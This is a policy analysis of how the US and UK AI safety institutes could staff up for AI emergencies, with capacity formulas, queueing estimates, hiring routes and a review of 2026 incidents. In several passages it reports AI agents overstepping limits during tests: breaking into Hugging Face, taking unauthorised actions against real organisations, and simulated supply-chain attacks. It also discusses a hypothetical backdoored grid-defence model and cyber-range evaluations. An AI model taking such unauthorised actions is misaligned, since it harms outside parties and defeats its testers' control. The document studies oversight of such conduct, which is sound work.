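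Others told the Associated Press that the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly strong, because CAISI had little part in the administration's decisions on Mythos, and officials working in the White House would at least be nearby for the next such decision. The evidence that the centre would get more money is weaker. Kratsios has said that CAISI needs more resources, but the $27 million request predates the October plan, and the centre is not among the exceptions that Akin lists from the White House's latest request.

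Moving the three officials would also remove more than a tenth of a staff in the twenties. They might spend a crisis briefing the President's advisers while the testers waited for instructions. The arrangement could still work if each official left a deputy in charge at NIST who had run an emergency exercise with the team.

The House bill would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a future administration to abolish or sideline the centre. It would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of the science committee have discussed putting it in the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, according to Transformer's sources, partly because the Commerce Department's task of promoting business can conflict with safety. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time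 a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

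## How much work a crisis creates and how fast staff can be added

An emergency would create much the same work for CAISI as for AISI, whichever department ends up running CAISI. Staff would have to establish what the AI model did, test what else it can do, advise on containing it, brief ministers or the White House, and check whether similar models have the same fault. Much of this would have to happen at once, because companies running similar systems will want to know whether theirs are affected long before the investigation ends.

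The table lists the eight kinds of expert that LawAI and IAPS think a crisis could require, and the tasks that suit each best. The pairings are approximate, since most of these experts could help with more than one task.

| Kind of expert | What they would do | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test abilities and trace harmful behaviour to a version of the model or its instructions | Establish what happened; test what else the model can do |
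| Data integrity and forensics | Find corrupted training data and trace its source | Establish what happened |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Study the model's inner workings and ways to control it | Test what else the model can do |
| Multi-agent safety | Work out how several AI systems affect each other and stop them colluding | Test what else the model can do |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitor a running model, restore an earlier version or shut it down | Advise on containment |
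| Adversarial defence | Remove backdoors and secure the weights | Advise on containment; check similar models |
| Application-layer security | Block abusive users and prompts that get round safeguards | Advise on containment |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare a developer's controls with official standards | Check similar models; brief ministers |

An appendix to the report adds a ninth kind of expert, security engineers, who protect data centres and stored model weights. Nobody on the list specialises in explaining uncertain results to a minister. LawAI and IAPS covered only technical AI experts and expected other members of the response team to know how government handles a crisis. At a small institute, the director and senior scientists would do much of the briefing while also supervising any outsiders.

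### The power-grid scenario

LawAI and IAPS work through two scenarios in detail, one of which is a suspected attack on the American electricity grid. In it, several regional grid operators have jointly deployed a frontier model that looks for cyberattacks and defends the network on its own. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flows, but the AI reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a type of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign state with a history of developing cyberweapons invaded a US ally.

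The operators' security team suspects a backdoor but can't find any malware. If the operators leave the AI running, it may be helping the attackers. If they switch it off, each operator goes back to its own older system, and they lose their shared threat detection when they may need it most.

The federal government sets up a task force, which would probably include CAISI, the FBI and the Department of Energy. The task force's AI specialists search the system's logs and decisions for signs of manipulation, and examine how the model was built and supplied. They try to find what triggers the backdoor by studying the model's inner workings and attacking the model. They may never be sure they have removed the backdoor, so they also design ways for people to override the system or shut it down. Meanwhile, they develop tests for other infrastructure and help plan a replacement.

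LawAI and IAPS assign six of the eight kinds of expert to this crisis, leaving out application-layer security and risk governance. Omitting risk governance seems a mistake, because someone would have to write the argument that a replacement was safe before the operators could rely on it, and they list that skill under risk governance.

They do not estimate how many people the work would take. If each of the six kinds of work needed five people every day for two weeks, the total would be 420 person-days. That number is invented, but it can be compared with the staff available.

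### A formula for the available work

A simple formula gives the work an institute can supply by a given day of a crisis:

Person-days by day T = f × N × T + R × (p − m) × (T − L)

N is the number of core staff, and f is the share of them who can move to the emergency. R is the number of outsiders, and p is how much work each one does compared with a core colleague. m is the core staff time each outsider takes up for coaching and checking. L is the onboarding lag in days, and the outsiders' part of the formula is zero until day L has passed.

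Suppose an institute has 25 core staff, about CAISI's size, and can move 60% of them for a 14-day crisis. Those 15 people supply 210 person-days if nobody takes a day off. The institute also brings in 20 outsiders, each of whom does 0.6 of a core staff member's work and takes up 0.2 of a core staff member's time. If the outsiders take 90 days to arrive, about as long as the faster federal hiring routes usually take, they add nothing. If they take three days, they add 88 person-days, bringing the total to 298.

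These inputs are illustrative, but the results do not depend much on their exact values. Each day cut from the lag adds eight person-days, about as much as one more permanent employee would supply over the fortnight. Outsiders with a 90-day lag would be little help even in a much longer crisis. By day 120 they would have supplied only 240 person-days, compared with 1,800 from the core staff.

The number of core staff matters even more. An institute with 100 core staff, roughly the number of technical staff at AISI, would supply 840 person-days in the fortnight without any outsiders, twice the invented workload for the power-grid crisis. The smaller institute would need about 48 outsiders arriving on day three to reach 420 person-days, and coaching them would take the equivalent of nearly 10 of its 15 available staff. That would leave only about five to lead the investigation, brief officials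 and make the difficult judgements. A count of person-days doesn't show this problem, because a day spent running standard tests counts the same as a day spent deciding what the results mean.

If the outsiders had trained with the team beforehand, so that each did 90% of a staff member's work and took up 10% of a staff member's time in coaching, the smaller institute would need only 24 of them. Coaching would occupy between two and three of its staff.

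### Why late help can slow a team down

The formula overstates newcomers' contribution in one way, because it assumes they take up no one's time until they start being useful. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, warned about this in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. His statement that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later" is now called Brooks's law, though he called it an "outrageous oversimplification", according to the Wikipedia article *Brooks's law*.

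Brooks blamed the time existing staff spend teaching newcomers and the extra time larger teams spend keeping each other informed. Fifteen people can form 105 pairs, while 35 people can form 595. Most pairs never need to talk, but the number that do tends to grow faster than the team. Some work also cannot be divided. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, gives the usual comparison between picking cotton, which ten people can do ten times as fast as one, and having a baby, which nine women cannot do any faster than one.

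Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) describes a simple model in which each newcomer uses up other people's effort before contributing any. The capacity formula can include this effect by subtracting coaching time from the first day. In the example of 20 outsiders and a three-day lag, this reduces their contribution from 88 to 76 person-days. If they need ten days of training, they do only four days of useful work each, and the institute ends the fortnight eight person-days worse off than if it had refused their help. The break-even training time is a little over nine days.

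The effect of the lag therefore depends on its cause. An expert waiting at home for a security clearance adds nothing but takes up little of the core team's time, whereas one who spends ten days asking the team how its tools work can leave it further behind.

Evidence for Brooks's law comes mostly from software projects, and it supports a weaker claim than the law itself. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), the largest study cited here, covered 201 open-source software projects on GitHub with more than 100,000 developers in total. In teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the number of people was associated with 22% to 30% less output per person.

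A team twice as large whose members each produce 22% to 30% less still produces 40% to 56% more in total. The GitHub results therefore show that extra people bring diminishing returns, but not that they make the team slower overall. The results compare teams of different sizes and don't test what happens when managers add people late. Some earlier studies also found that larger teams were more productive per person. Gote and colleagues argue that poor project selection and missing variables could explain the disagreement.

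They also found that developers were less productive in teams where people more often edited code written by someone else. This may be more relevant to a surge, because outsiders in a crisis would spend most of their time using other people's tools and notes.

Project records from QSM, which sells software for estimating projects, are also evidence against the strict version of the law. Large teams did not take notably longer than average, but they had higher costs and lower quality. For an AI institute, lower quality would be the worse problem, because a wrong test result could lead a minister to shut down a safe system or leave a dangerous one running.

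Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick studied staffing delays with a computer simulation based on interviews with 27 project managers. In an example from their paper *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models* (1987), hiring took 40 working days and a newcomer needed another 80 to become fully productive. They based one staffing rule on the practice of a large American computer manufacturer, whose managers became reluctant to add people once the time left was less than one and a half times the combined delay, or 180 working days in the example. In a 14-day emergency, the same rule would favour adding people freely only if the combined delay was about nine days or less, which matches the break-even point above only by coincidence.

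The simulation also suggests that part-time help is less efficient. When everyone worked half-time on a project, it took 22% more person-days, mostly because twice as many people had to keep each other informed. The training burden depended on the number of newcomers rather than the hours they worked, so 20 experts lent half-time would need about as much training as 20 full-time ones but do half the work. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* used a related simulation and found that staff turnover and the speed of hiring and absorbing people could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40% to 60%. These results come from a model of software projects, so the exact percentages should not be applied to an AI emergency.

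McConnell thinks people apply Brooks's law far too often. The law holds only if training newcomers takes more work than they eventually contribute, which he thinks is rare. Managers also underestimate how late their projects are, so they turn down people who would have had months to make up for their training time. Officials could easily make the same mistake by refusing outsiders in the first week of a ten-week crisis. He adds that well-documented projects with clearly divided tasks can safely take on people later.

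I think McConnell is right about long projects, but Brooks's warning is more useful for a crisis lasting days. The five crisis tasks differ in how easily managers can divide them. Checking similar models is the easiest to divide, since each outsider can run the same tests on a different model. Finding out why one model failed is much harder to divide, and an institute would do better to leave it to a small group who already know each other's work.

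### Why queues grow so quickly near full capacity

An emergency also delays the institute's ordinary testing. New models arrive at irregular intervals, and some take much longer to test than others, so a team needs spare time to catch up after a busy spell. If the team is almost always busy, each delay carries over into the next job.

If requests arrive at random and test lengths vary randomly, the simplest queueing formula gives the average wait as the average test length multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the team is busy. The table applies this formula to tests that take a week on average, and also shows the wait if four equally skilled teams share a single queue.

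| Share of time busy | Average wait with one team | Average wait with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | Less than a day |
| 80% | 4 weeks | 5 days |
| 90% | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 95% | 19 weeks | 4.5 weeks |

With a single team that could complete 52 tests a year, the average wait would be about four weeks if 42 requests arrived in a year and more than nine weeks if 47 did. Larger institutes have an advantage because any free team with the right skills can take the next job, but a free biology team would not help with a backlog of cyber tests.

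A crisis takes away testers while requests keep coming. Suppose a testing team is normally busy 80% of the time and loses 60% of its capacity for two weeks. Ignoring random variation, it would then need about four weeks to clear the backlog. A team that is normally 90% busy would need ten weeks, and one that is 50% busy would need about three days. Keeping some testers underused in normal times is therefore a form of surge capacity, though it looks wasteful in a budget review.

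### Deadlines that depend on the tester

Delays like these would have legal consequences under a plan OpenAI published in June 2026. Tests by CAISI would become mandatory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, though developers would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

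Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed the plan clause by clause. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the test requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. An emergency would make CAISI very busy and so weaken the requirement. A fault found in one company's model could take testers away from the next company's model, which could then go on sale untested.

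Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission to release. A short extension would cover most of the delay from a short crisis. In the example of a team that is normally 90% busy, a two-week emergency would leave a backlog equal to about a week of the whole team's work, so a model submitted the day the testers returned would wait roughly one week longer than usual. However, extensions could let a slow or badly funded agency hold up products it has no power to ban, and OpenAI designed the plan to avoid a single government gatekeeper. If CAISI were overloaded all year, extensions would only postpone the problem, and Congress would have to pay for more testers or accept that some models would go untested.

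## How the institutes coped with the demands of 2026

Both institutes had bursts of urgent work in 2026, and the dates of their reports show roughly how fast they could respond. The dates are an imperfect guide because testers often see a model before its developer announces it and both institutes keep some results private.

### Mythos in the spring

AISI could publish findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it on 7 April because its staff had already built the tests. In one set, a model has to break into small computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must attack from start to finish. Its main range,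 The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The range had no defenders, so AISI could say that Mythos was able to attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not tell whether it would beat a well-defended one. Extra staff could not have answered that question in six days, because a defended range takes months to build.

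The first results were also soon out of date. Around the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones too. This suggested that the gains described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* were not limited to one developer. On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which the April version had failed to finish, in three of ten. It also completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter tests every time, so those tests were no longer hard enough to measure its ability.

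The American government had a different problem. IFP describes a White House task force hastily set up within days of the release, and an impromptu meeting at which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of banks. But weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

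CAISI had access, but its findings seem to have had little influence. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, offline. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest between people with influence over the President, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and a former AI adviser. Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

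This is the clearest case where more testers would have changed nothing. CAISI had tested the model in time, and its parent department had the legal power to act, but nobody was required to consider CAISI's results before deciding.

### Breaches in July and August

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a House hearing the next day, Jay Obernolte cited the attack as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent, FedScoop reported. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

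CAISI's published work that week was a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, released on 23 July. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside the independent groups METR and Redwood Research, and any help CAISI gave appears not to have been made public.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during cyber tests. Reuters reported that the company blamed a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organizations it could reach had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

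Governments could not easily have found these breaches themselves. An official who spent ten minutes on each run would need about 13 working years to check 141,000 of them. Software could shorten that greatly, but officials would still need Anthropic's permission to see the records.

AISI had its own incident in the same week, while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

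According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of a security alert on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following days they checked all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. They also notified GitHub, the code-sharing site on which the agents had acted, and contacted other affected parties. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Another testing organisation reported similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

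Noticing the problem took the longest. The unauthorised activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came the following Tuesday. AISI had no system for watching tests as they ran, so general security monitoring caught the activity. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet.

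These failures seem to have come from a shortage of staff, or at least of staff time. AISI had money for a monitoring system and did not need a company's permission or a new law to build one. But someone had to stop testing models long enough to ask whether the test environment was still safe, and that is easy to postpone when new models keep arriving.

The repairs took far longer than the emergency. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and assigned several teams to the work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They added live monitoring and controls on internet access, and changed how they design tests. AISI resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, nine weeks after the alert, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October, more than twelve weeks after the alert, it published an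 analysis of why the main model had behaved as it did.

A plan that covers only the first fortnight would miss most of this work. Suppose a cyber team that is normally busy 80% of the time loses half its capacity for nine weeks. It would build up a backlog equal to 2.7 weeks of the whole team's work. Back at full capacity, the team would have a fifth of its time to spare, so clearing the backlog would take more than 13 weeks. If this had happened to AISI's cyber team, the team would have caught up in early January 2027.

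Outside testers also lost access to models in August, when Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. It announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It released its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so outside testers may have had little time to examine the model's hacking abilities beforehand.

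### Five flagship models in one month

September would have been busy even without the repairs. According to the companies' announcements, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the more restricted Mythos 5.1 early in the month, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. These were five flagship models from three American companies, not counting smaller models such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or open-weight releases from China.

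AISI had tested just over one model a month on average up to the end of 2025. A single team that took a week to test each model could not have kept up with five new models in 30 days, and its backlog would have grown as long as that pace continued. Counting only new releases also understates the demand, since AISI's May results showed that a later version of an existing model can need testing again.

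By 26 October, the AISI blog had one report on a named model released in September. The report, published on 28 September, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had tested Astra before its release, so OpenAI may have received results much sooner than the public. AISI may also have tested other September models without publishing the results. It had no access to Mythos 5.1 for part of September.

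The table compares AISI's public turnaround times.

| Starting point | AISI's public report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | First findings, 13 April | 6 days |
| Z.ai releases the open-weight model GLM-5.2, 16 June | Comparison with closed models, between 7 and 21 July | 3 to 5 weeks |
| AISI's security alert, 28 July | Incident report, 4 August | 7 days |
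| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Simulated supply-chain attacks, 28 September | 25 days |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Results on AISI's hardest range, 1 December | 89 days |

AISI was fastest when it had early access and tests ready to use, or when the problem was in its own systems. Delay mattered more for some reports than for others. The July comparison showed that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months (AISI, 2026), and a few more weeks made little difference to that finding. The 89 days before the Astra range results mattered more, because OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its risk scale.

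CAISI's speed in September is much harder to judge because the administration had restricted what CAISI could publish. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that the US government was among Astra's first testers and helped write the rules for access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. If that is right, American agencies had the early access that AISI lacked, but it is unclear how many people they had to use it.

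### A five-month test solved at the first attempt

After April, AISI started building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI's staff expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

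The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI published these results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and had not yet tested other companies' models on the range.

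Computing costs were small. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000, or roughly two or three days' pay for one of AISI's best-paid researchers. But the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Staff can start many runs at once, but even a very large team would have waited nearly two days for a typical GPT-6 Astra run.

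The institutes were mainly short of people to design tests. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would roughly double in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. For a range to last another year after that, its tasks would have to be about twelve times as long as any that models could complete when the work began. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the February trend, so even that might not have been enough.

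Building tests faster also leads to mistakes. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In the July tests, faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. More people checking the tests before use might have caught both errors. The December result would probably still stand as a warning, but it is weaker than it looks because the range had no human defenders and AISI had switched off some Windows protections.

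The NCSC published advice to British organisations alongside the results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. He expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027. The Department for Work and Pensions was already recovering from an AI-assisted attack that had taken some of its online services down for days. If such attacks become more common, ministers will more often want AISI's cyber specialists, who are also building the next range.

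### Authority or staff

Transformer argues that CAISI's main weakness is a lack of authority and influence, because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Raising its budget to AISI's level might not change that. The June decisions on Mythos and Fable, CISA's long wait for access, and AISI's loss of access in September all support this view.

AISI does not want to become a regulator. On 12 October 2026, its staff warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. They proposed working with developers on better ones, but said they were not seeking to mandate requirements.

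However, comparing the two institutes suggests that staff numbers matter too. Neither has power over developers, yet AISI seems to have had more effect on them. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attempts to break safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back, according to The Star. AISI is much larger, but it also has closer ties to the rest of its government and more freedom to publish, so the difference can't be due to size alone.

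Twice as many staff would almost certainly not have changed the American decisions on Mythos. They probably would have changed the outcome of AISI's July incident, since a few more engineers could have built live monitoring earlier. They would also have helped with the repairs that followed, and with building several hard ranges at once. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August on a voluntary American framework for testing models' hacking abilities. That framework also depends on staff, because agreements to submit models for testing help only if somebody has time to test them.

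Washington was therefore limited more by a lack of authority, and London usually by a shortage of skilled people, except when the Americans held up access. The two limits also interact. If a British law had guaranteed AISI access to all five of September's flagship models, the models would have arrived while AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests and was still rebuilding the systems needed to run them.

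## Hiring, clearance, secondment and contracts

According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. Nine months earlier, the centre was recruiting software engineers, cyber specialists and biologists. American companies announced five flagship models in September 2026. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as ways to get involved.

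LawAI and IAPS compared the quickest ways for an American agency to hire someone temporarily. They looked for routes that skip the examinations and rankings of ordinary federal recruitment and let people work only when needed. Even the best of these have historically taken three to six months on average. The table compares them with the main contract routes.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Main limit | Time |
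|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home employer or both | No for-profit companies | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | No work that regular staff already do | Could be quick, but needs an internal review |
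| Schedule A, critical hiring need | Anyone | The agency | 60 days in any 12 months | Days or weeks at best |
| Schedule A, university faculty | Faculty of accredited universities | The agency | 130 working days a year | Usually weeks or months |
| Order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | The agency | No decisions on the government's behalf | Weeks, or up to two months |
| New contract with several suppliers | The suppliers' staff | The agency | Needs enough competing suppliers | Several months or more |

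### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments without the traditional hiring process, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The borrowed person may lead a project but may not supervise federal employees.

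Cost is the main attraction for a centre as poor as CAISI. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, as the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit* explains, and the home employer usually keeps paying the salary. A charitable foundation can also cover the cost by giving money to the home employer. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI, are nonprofits that probably qualify.

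Companies do not qualify for the IPA, even public benefit corporations like Anthropic, whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as profit. LawAI and IAPS could not say whether OpenAI, which has both a nonprofit and a for-profit part, would be eligible. An institute therefore cannot use the IPA to bring in most of the people who build the newest models. It works better for evaluation and for research on attacks against models, where nonprofits and universities have strong teams.

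The paperwork is also slow the first time an agency borrows someone from a nonprofit. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the nonprofit must send the agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status. The agency cannot certify the nonprofit until it has a particular person to borrow. The certification is then permanent, and other agencies can rely on it. CAISI could therefore borrow one person from each useful nonprofit in a quiet month and save time on every later loan. Federally funded research centres on the National Science Foundation's list need no certification.

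Lawyers on both sides then have to agree the terms. LawAI and IAPS think this could take days for one new partner but two weeks or more if several negotiated at once. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, confirms that assignments may be intermittent, so an agency can sign the agreements in advance. But the home employer can end an assignment at any time, and OPM recommends 30 days' notice but does not require it. A university willing to lend one professor might still refuse to lend four during an emergency in term time.

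Guest researchers work at NIST while another institution employs them. This may be the most practical route for foreign scientists, because NIST requires CAISI employees to be US citizens but the rule may not apply to guests. A foreign guest could help build or check unclassified tests but would be of little use once the work became classified. CAISI's measurement team also takes postdoctoral researchers through a National Academies programme with application rounds in February and August, so a candidate who missed the August round would have to wait until February.

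CAISI could also borrow federal employees from other agencies on what the government calls details. They stay on their own agency's payroll, and the borrowing agency normally reimburses it. A detailee already knows how government works and may have a clearance. But the agencies with the most relevant staff, such as the NSA, would probably be working on the same crisis. Detailees can also lose weeks or months while the new agency decides whether to accept their clearance, even if it is higher than the job requires.

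### Temporary federal jobs

An agency that wants someone from an AI company has to appoint that person directly. One law lets most agencies appoint experts and consultants from anywhere. The maximum pay is about $163,000 a year, or roughly $630 a working day, but appointees can waive this pay and keep drawing their usual salary. They can work intermittently for as many years as the agency wants.

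These experts are not allowed to do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. That is a serious problem for CAISI because its most obvious need in an emergency would be more people to run the same tests as its own staff. The route is suited to bringing in people with skills CAISI lacks, perhaps in tracing corrupted training data. Agencies must review each role to make sure it follows the rules, and few have much practice. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in 2021, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for finding them.

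Schedule A, a set of exceptions to ordinary federal hiring, doesn't bar appointees from doing regular work. One exception allows a 30-day appointment for any "critical hiring need", with one 30-day extension. LawAI and IAPS think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. Another covers university faculty for up to 130 working days a year and requires no agreement with the university. Appointees under either exception go on the federal pay scale and can't waive their pay, though some could also keep an outside salary if they had a special status for short-term employees. Financial conflict-of-interest rules apply to all these appointments.

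Direct-hire authority also lets agencies skip the rankings. OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. An expert told LawAI and IAPS that direct hiring had occasionally taken only several days, not counting clearance. But agencies must advertise the posts and give priority to some federal workers who have lost their jobs, so direct hiring is less suitable for a two-week emergency.

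The Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange is the only federal loan scheme that admits company staff. Both reports want something similar for AI specialists across the government. Mahmood also proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range, which could nearly double CAISI's staff. Both ideas need Congress. OPM could create a Schedule A exception for AI emergencies without Congress, which looks like the best first step because it could happen in months. It would not raise pay, but that should matter less to someone who comes for three weeks and keeps an outside salary.

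Interest in government work is probably not the main constraint on hiring. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for 1,000 technical fellows serving one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of those people could evaluate a frontier model, and ordinary federal screening could make it harder to find the ones who can, because some strong AI researchers have no advanced degree.

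### Contracts

A contract avoids much of this, because the outsider remains a company's employee and the agency buys a service. The agency can sign a framework contract with several suppliers and leave the quantity of work open. When it needs help, it issues a task order, and the suppliers compete for it. Setting up the framework generally takes several months or more, but contracting experts told LawAI and IAPS that each order then takes weeks, or one to two months at the upper end. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has long signed such contracts before disasters.

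Even a task order that takes three weeks would come too late for a two-week crisis. A retainer is faster because named experts go through clearance and get their badges in advance, then bill only for the hours they work. An agency can also redirect people already working for it under another contract if the terms allow. Alliant 2, a large government technology contract, covers AI and includes IBM among its suppliers, but it is mostly for modernising agencies' computer systems.

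If no suitable contract is in place, a contracting officer can declare "unusual and compelling urgency". The agency can then skip full competition and the public notice, and the supplier doesn't have to complete the normal registration first. A rival's formal protest does not stop the work while auditors consider it. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments have a more flexible power, called other transaction authority, which the Commerce Department lacks. Agencies used it for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments during the pandemic, but it is meant for research and prototypes and would be poorly suited to contracting for extra testers.

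Contractors may investigate, test and advise, but federal officials must make the decisions and know enough to challenge the advice. Contractors also may not direct federal employees. A few permanent staff would therefore have to manage the contractors, which limits how many contractors CAISI could use.

Even a short emergency could use up most of a small institute's contract budget. If 20 specialists each charged $2,000 a day (an invented rate) for 14 days, the bill would be $560,000. That is about two-thirds of the $850,000 a year that CAISI would have for contracts if it had a $10 million budget and divided it according to IFP's percentages. It could pay for one such emergency a year, but only if it had not already spent the money on ordinary work. A retainer would therefore guarantee little unless the institute also set aside money for the specialists' fees.

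### Security clearance

People brought in through any of these routes still need a security clearance if their work involves classified information. According to LawAI and IAPS, a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

Official clearance times look shorter because the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* covers military, civilian and contractor cases across the government, while ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports figures for contractors alone.

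| Average time in days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| All personnel, fastest 90% of cases, October to December 2025 | 92 | 205 |
| Contractors, fastest 90% of cases, same months | 156 | 227 |

The government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), so the contractor figures are a better guide for outside experts arriving on a contract. Those figures also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which may include many researchers who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives. The clearance agency has since started to report an average for all cases, which ClearanceJobs gives as 243 days for Top Secret.

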